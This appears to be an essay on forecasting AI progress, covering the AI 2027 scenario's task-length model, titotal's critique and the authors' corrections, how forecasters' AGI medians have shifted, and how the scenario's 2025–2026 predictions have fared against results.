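In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala thought that, of the conditions that help experts judge well, only the tolerance of errors clearly favoured AI forecasters. They considered feedback one of the most important conditions, because experts improve when they quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who predicted in 1970 that human-level AI would be built could work a whole career without finding out.

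Forecasters now learn from their mistakes much sooner. Cotra corrected her forecast of task lengths within about a month. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checks a survey's predictions against a year of results. Forecasters also have more aids, which matters because simple formulas often predict more accurately than the experts whose criteria they use.

However, this feedback is about test scores and revenue, not the singularity. A forecaster could become excellent at predicting next month's results and still be wrong about what happens once AI does all the research. The best short-range forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about the long run, so practice at short-range forecasting may not improve long-range forecasts.

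### Steady work and insight

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that needs only steady work, which they call "grind", from progress that needs a new idea. People predict grind fairly well. Managers can often estimate how long a project will take if they aren't doing the work themselves, and even video games, which need plenty of creativity, usually come out without absurd delays. Moore's law may be the best example, since the efforts of many thousands of engineers average out to a smooth curve.

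It is hard to predict when a new idea will come. "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to" (2012) gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The paper said the conjecture's age suggested that a solution wasn't close, but that any estimate would need a very wide margin of error. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI.

The proof was a surprise, but its timing fits their warning and was well within the sort of margin they had in mind. By a common rule of thumb, something that has lasted 153 years has a 14 in 167 chance, or about 8 percent, of ending within the next 14 years.

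The proof weakens the distinction between the two kinds of progress. AI companies reached this level largely by steadily adding computing power and improving training. If machines can search for ideas, more computing yields more ideas, and forecasters may be able to predict roughly how many open problems AI will solve in a year without knowing which. Individual insights would remain unpredictable, but their total would follow a trend, much as individual engineers' discoveries average out in Moore's law.

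This applies best to problems like the Riemann hypothesis, where mathematicians know exactly what needs proving and could recognise a proof. Armstrong and Sotala noted that any insights AI needs are harder to forecast, because nobody knows what they are. A forecaster who reasons that AI will arrive when computers match the brain's speed therefore still has to show that no new idea is necessary. But a sceptic can't infer a late date from the need for a new idea, because that need widens the range of possible dates in both directions.

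### The model behind AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to describe the arrival of superhuman AI as concretely as they could. A concrete scenario is easy to check but unlikely to come true in every detail. If it has five independent details, each with a 70 percent chance of coming true, the chance that all five do is about 17 percent. Co-author Eli Lifland said on episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026) that they had given the particular goals of their fictional AI perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right. It is fairer to judge such a scenario by its direction and pace than by its details.

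The date came partly from a separate model, which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used in *Timelines Forecast* to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. With such a coder, an AI company could use 5 percent of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI programmers as it has human ones, each working thirty times as fast as its best engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extends METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability. In March 2025 the figure was 15 minutes, and they estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. They disagreed about how long a task a superhuman coder must be able to complete, with Lifland choosing ten years and Jurkovic about six weeks.

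The forecast has a cause as well as a trend, since it assumes that better AI speeds up AI research. But it also includes an acceleration that has nothing to do with this. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance, and Jurkovic 40 percent, that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before, because the step from one-month tasks to two-month tasks might be easier than the step from one hour to two. The doublings then take

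4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

in total, however many there are. If t is the number of months since March 2025, the task length is

15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.6

which becomes infinite at the end of 2028. This is a mild case of hyperbolic growth, equivalent to an exponent of about 1.15 in the general growth equation that Sandberg discussed.

The table varies the 10 percent. It leaves out the effect of AI on research and counts 2,000 working hours to a year.

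| Each doubling is shorter by | Six-week tasks | Ten-year tasks | Infinite tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | Late 2028 | Spring 2031 | Never |
| 5% | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 | Late 2032 |
| 10% | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 | End of 2028 |
| 20% | Late 2026 | Early 2027 | Early 2027 |

Lifland's requirement is about eighty times Jurkovic's. That difference moves the forecast date by more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by only eight months if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. The 10 percent figure therefore greatly changes how much their disagreement matters, yet the original model gave it no margin of error.

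### titotal's critique and the reply

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, worked out this formula and objected to it because the date of infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 percent, not on what AI can do today. When another reader changed the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, and its median was 2035.

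titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by far more than Jurkovic's own estimate of 3 to 30 percent. And with only eleven measurements to fit, very different curves worked about equally well. One gave infinite task lengths by 2030, while another, with just as many adjustable numbers, gave a few months. titotal drew six curves in all, each with a plausible story behind it, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to never.

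The forecasters paid titotal $500 and published a full answer in December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They had found an error in the code. They had meant AI to multiply the speed of progress by 1.87 at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the program used 3.06. Correcting this alone delayed the median forecast by nine months. All the corrections combined, including some from another critic, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's numbers. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

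They stood by the acceleration, though, and said they should have given it more weight. By METR's definition, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite task length, so if such an AI ever exists, the curve must reach infinity at a definite date. They also argued that a lower starting point should come with a slower first doubling, so anyone who changes one number should change the other too.

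The second point is a good answer to the nanosecond test. The first supports the forecast less than it seems to, because it concerns the end of the curve, and task lengths could double steadily for years before shooting up at the last moment. Lifland tried to estimate the curve's shape by judging how hard each step would be before he looked at what his answers implied, which helps keep the result from influencing the estimates. He found that each doubling would take about 7 percent less time than the one before for steps between hours and weeks, and about 30 percent less for steps between weeks and years. By his own estimates, the forecast's curve was too steep at the start and too shallow later.

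Which tasks people measure also matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at some easily checked software tasks that would take a person years or decades. At 90 percent reliability, it predicts a task length of only hours or days. A single curve for "task length" does not show this difference.

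titotal's wider complaint was that people were basing life decisions on a shoddy model. The authors replied that the alternative is intuition alone, and that someone deciding whether to spend three years at law school makes an assumption about AI whether he means to or not. Both have a point. A rough model is better than an unexamined hunch if readers treat its dates as rough, but simulations and charts can make a guess look like a measurement. Because titotal was anonymous, the authors also had to judge the criticism without knowing its source, and it persuaded them to change their numbers.

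### How the dates have moved

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50 percent chance, were later. The most likely year and the median differ whenever a forecast has a long tail. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. It also lists two forecasters' past medians for AGI. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds a later change.

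| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

A new model was one of several causes of the delay during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed a smaller boost from AI before that point. The dates moved earlier in 2026 because AI was improving at coding faster than the group had expected.

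In August the group reported that three methods gave similar dates for full automation of coding. One used task lengths, another the speed-up of programmers, and the third AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo found this encouraging because he had only guessed the inputs and left the calculation to the model. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group admits it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing. Lifland had also seen results from a simplified version before he set some of his numbers.

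The biggest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose it. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

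Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that other people changed their forecasts after the same METR report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Their agreement would be more convincing if each had found separate evidence.

The changes in these forecasts are a good sign, because they suggest that the forecasters respond to evidence, but they also show how uncertain any one date is. Lifland's median date for AGI moved four years later in nine months, then began moving earlier. His group's dates also assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows, so a real-world forecast also needs an estimate of what governments and companies will do.

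### How AI 2027 has done so far

The authors first graded their predictions in February 2026. They compared how far each measure had moved with how far they had expected it to.

| Measure | Predicted for 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
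| A company worth $500 billion | June | October |

The programming test had started at 72 percent, so AI made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Across all the measures, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. Averaging the fifteen predictions individually would have given 75 percent, but seven of them concerned computing power, so they weighted each category equally instead. That choice made their own forecast look worse, which is some reassurance that they graded it fairly.

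One grade depended on which forecast they compared with the results. Task lengths had grown 1.04 times as fast as the model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as in a graph the authors had shared. The graph didn't come from the model, as titotal had already pointed out.

By August the overall pace had risen to between 70 and 90 percent. Kokotajlo calculated that a steady 75 percent would bring full automation of coding in mid-2027. Some of the scenario's political predictions had failed by then. As far as the authors could tell, China's government had not merged the country's AI projects. The leading American companies had not reached the predicted level of security. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* describes an outsider's project that also follows the scenario and publishes the evidence for and against each prediction.

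In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimate is right, AI was speeding up its own development by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Other measures are still behind the forecast. The original model implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete three-week tasks 80 percent of the time, but METR's latest figure is about one working week at 50 percent. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would reach yearly revenue of $55 billion and a value of $2.5 trillion in 2026.

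So far AI 2027 has been right about the direction of progress but has somewhat overestimated its speed, which is a good result for such a detailed forecast. But its most important predictions, about what happens after AI takes over the research, can't be checked yet. Even if revenue and test scores keep rising at 75 percent of the predicted pace, we can't infer from that whether the later events will happen late or not at all.

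### A sceptical forecast

The same questions apply to Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study of how efficient computer chips can become. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. Erdil also sees about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50 percent.

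The forecast about 2029 is fairly easy to check. The forecast of "full automation" is harder to check, because someone has to decide whether it includes jobs that people keep by law or by preference. A reader who has only the two numbers can't tell whether each is based on a cause or a trend, and so is relying on Erdil's authority. To vary the assumptions, or to see whether a small change in history would change the forecast, the reader needs to know which kind of work Erdil expects to be automated last.

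Hiding the forecaster's name makes a surprising difference to how a forecast sounds. A 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion in about two years sounds reassuring from a sceptic, but would sound alarming from a stranger. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a plan either way.

Erdil has also made interim predictions. He expects AI to be able to beat any video game sold on Steam by next year, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. These predictions are clear enough to grade, but they won't do much to settle his disagreement with Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027 and presumably expects it to beat those games too.

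The end of 2028 will be a better test, though not a decisive one. Suppose a reader starts out trusting both men equally and takes Kokotajlo's forecast to be exactly a 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion by then. The reader should end up 62 percent confident in Erdil's view if none has happened, or 71 percent confident in Kokotajlo's if one has.
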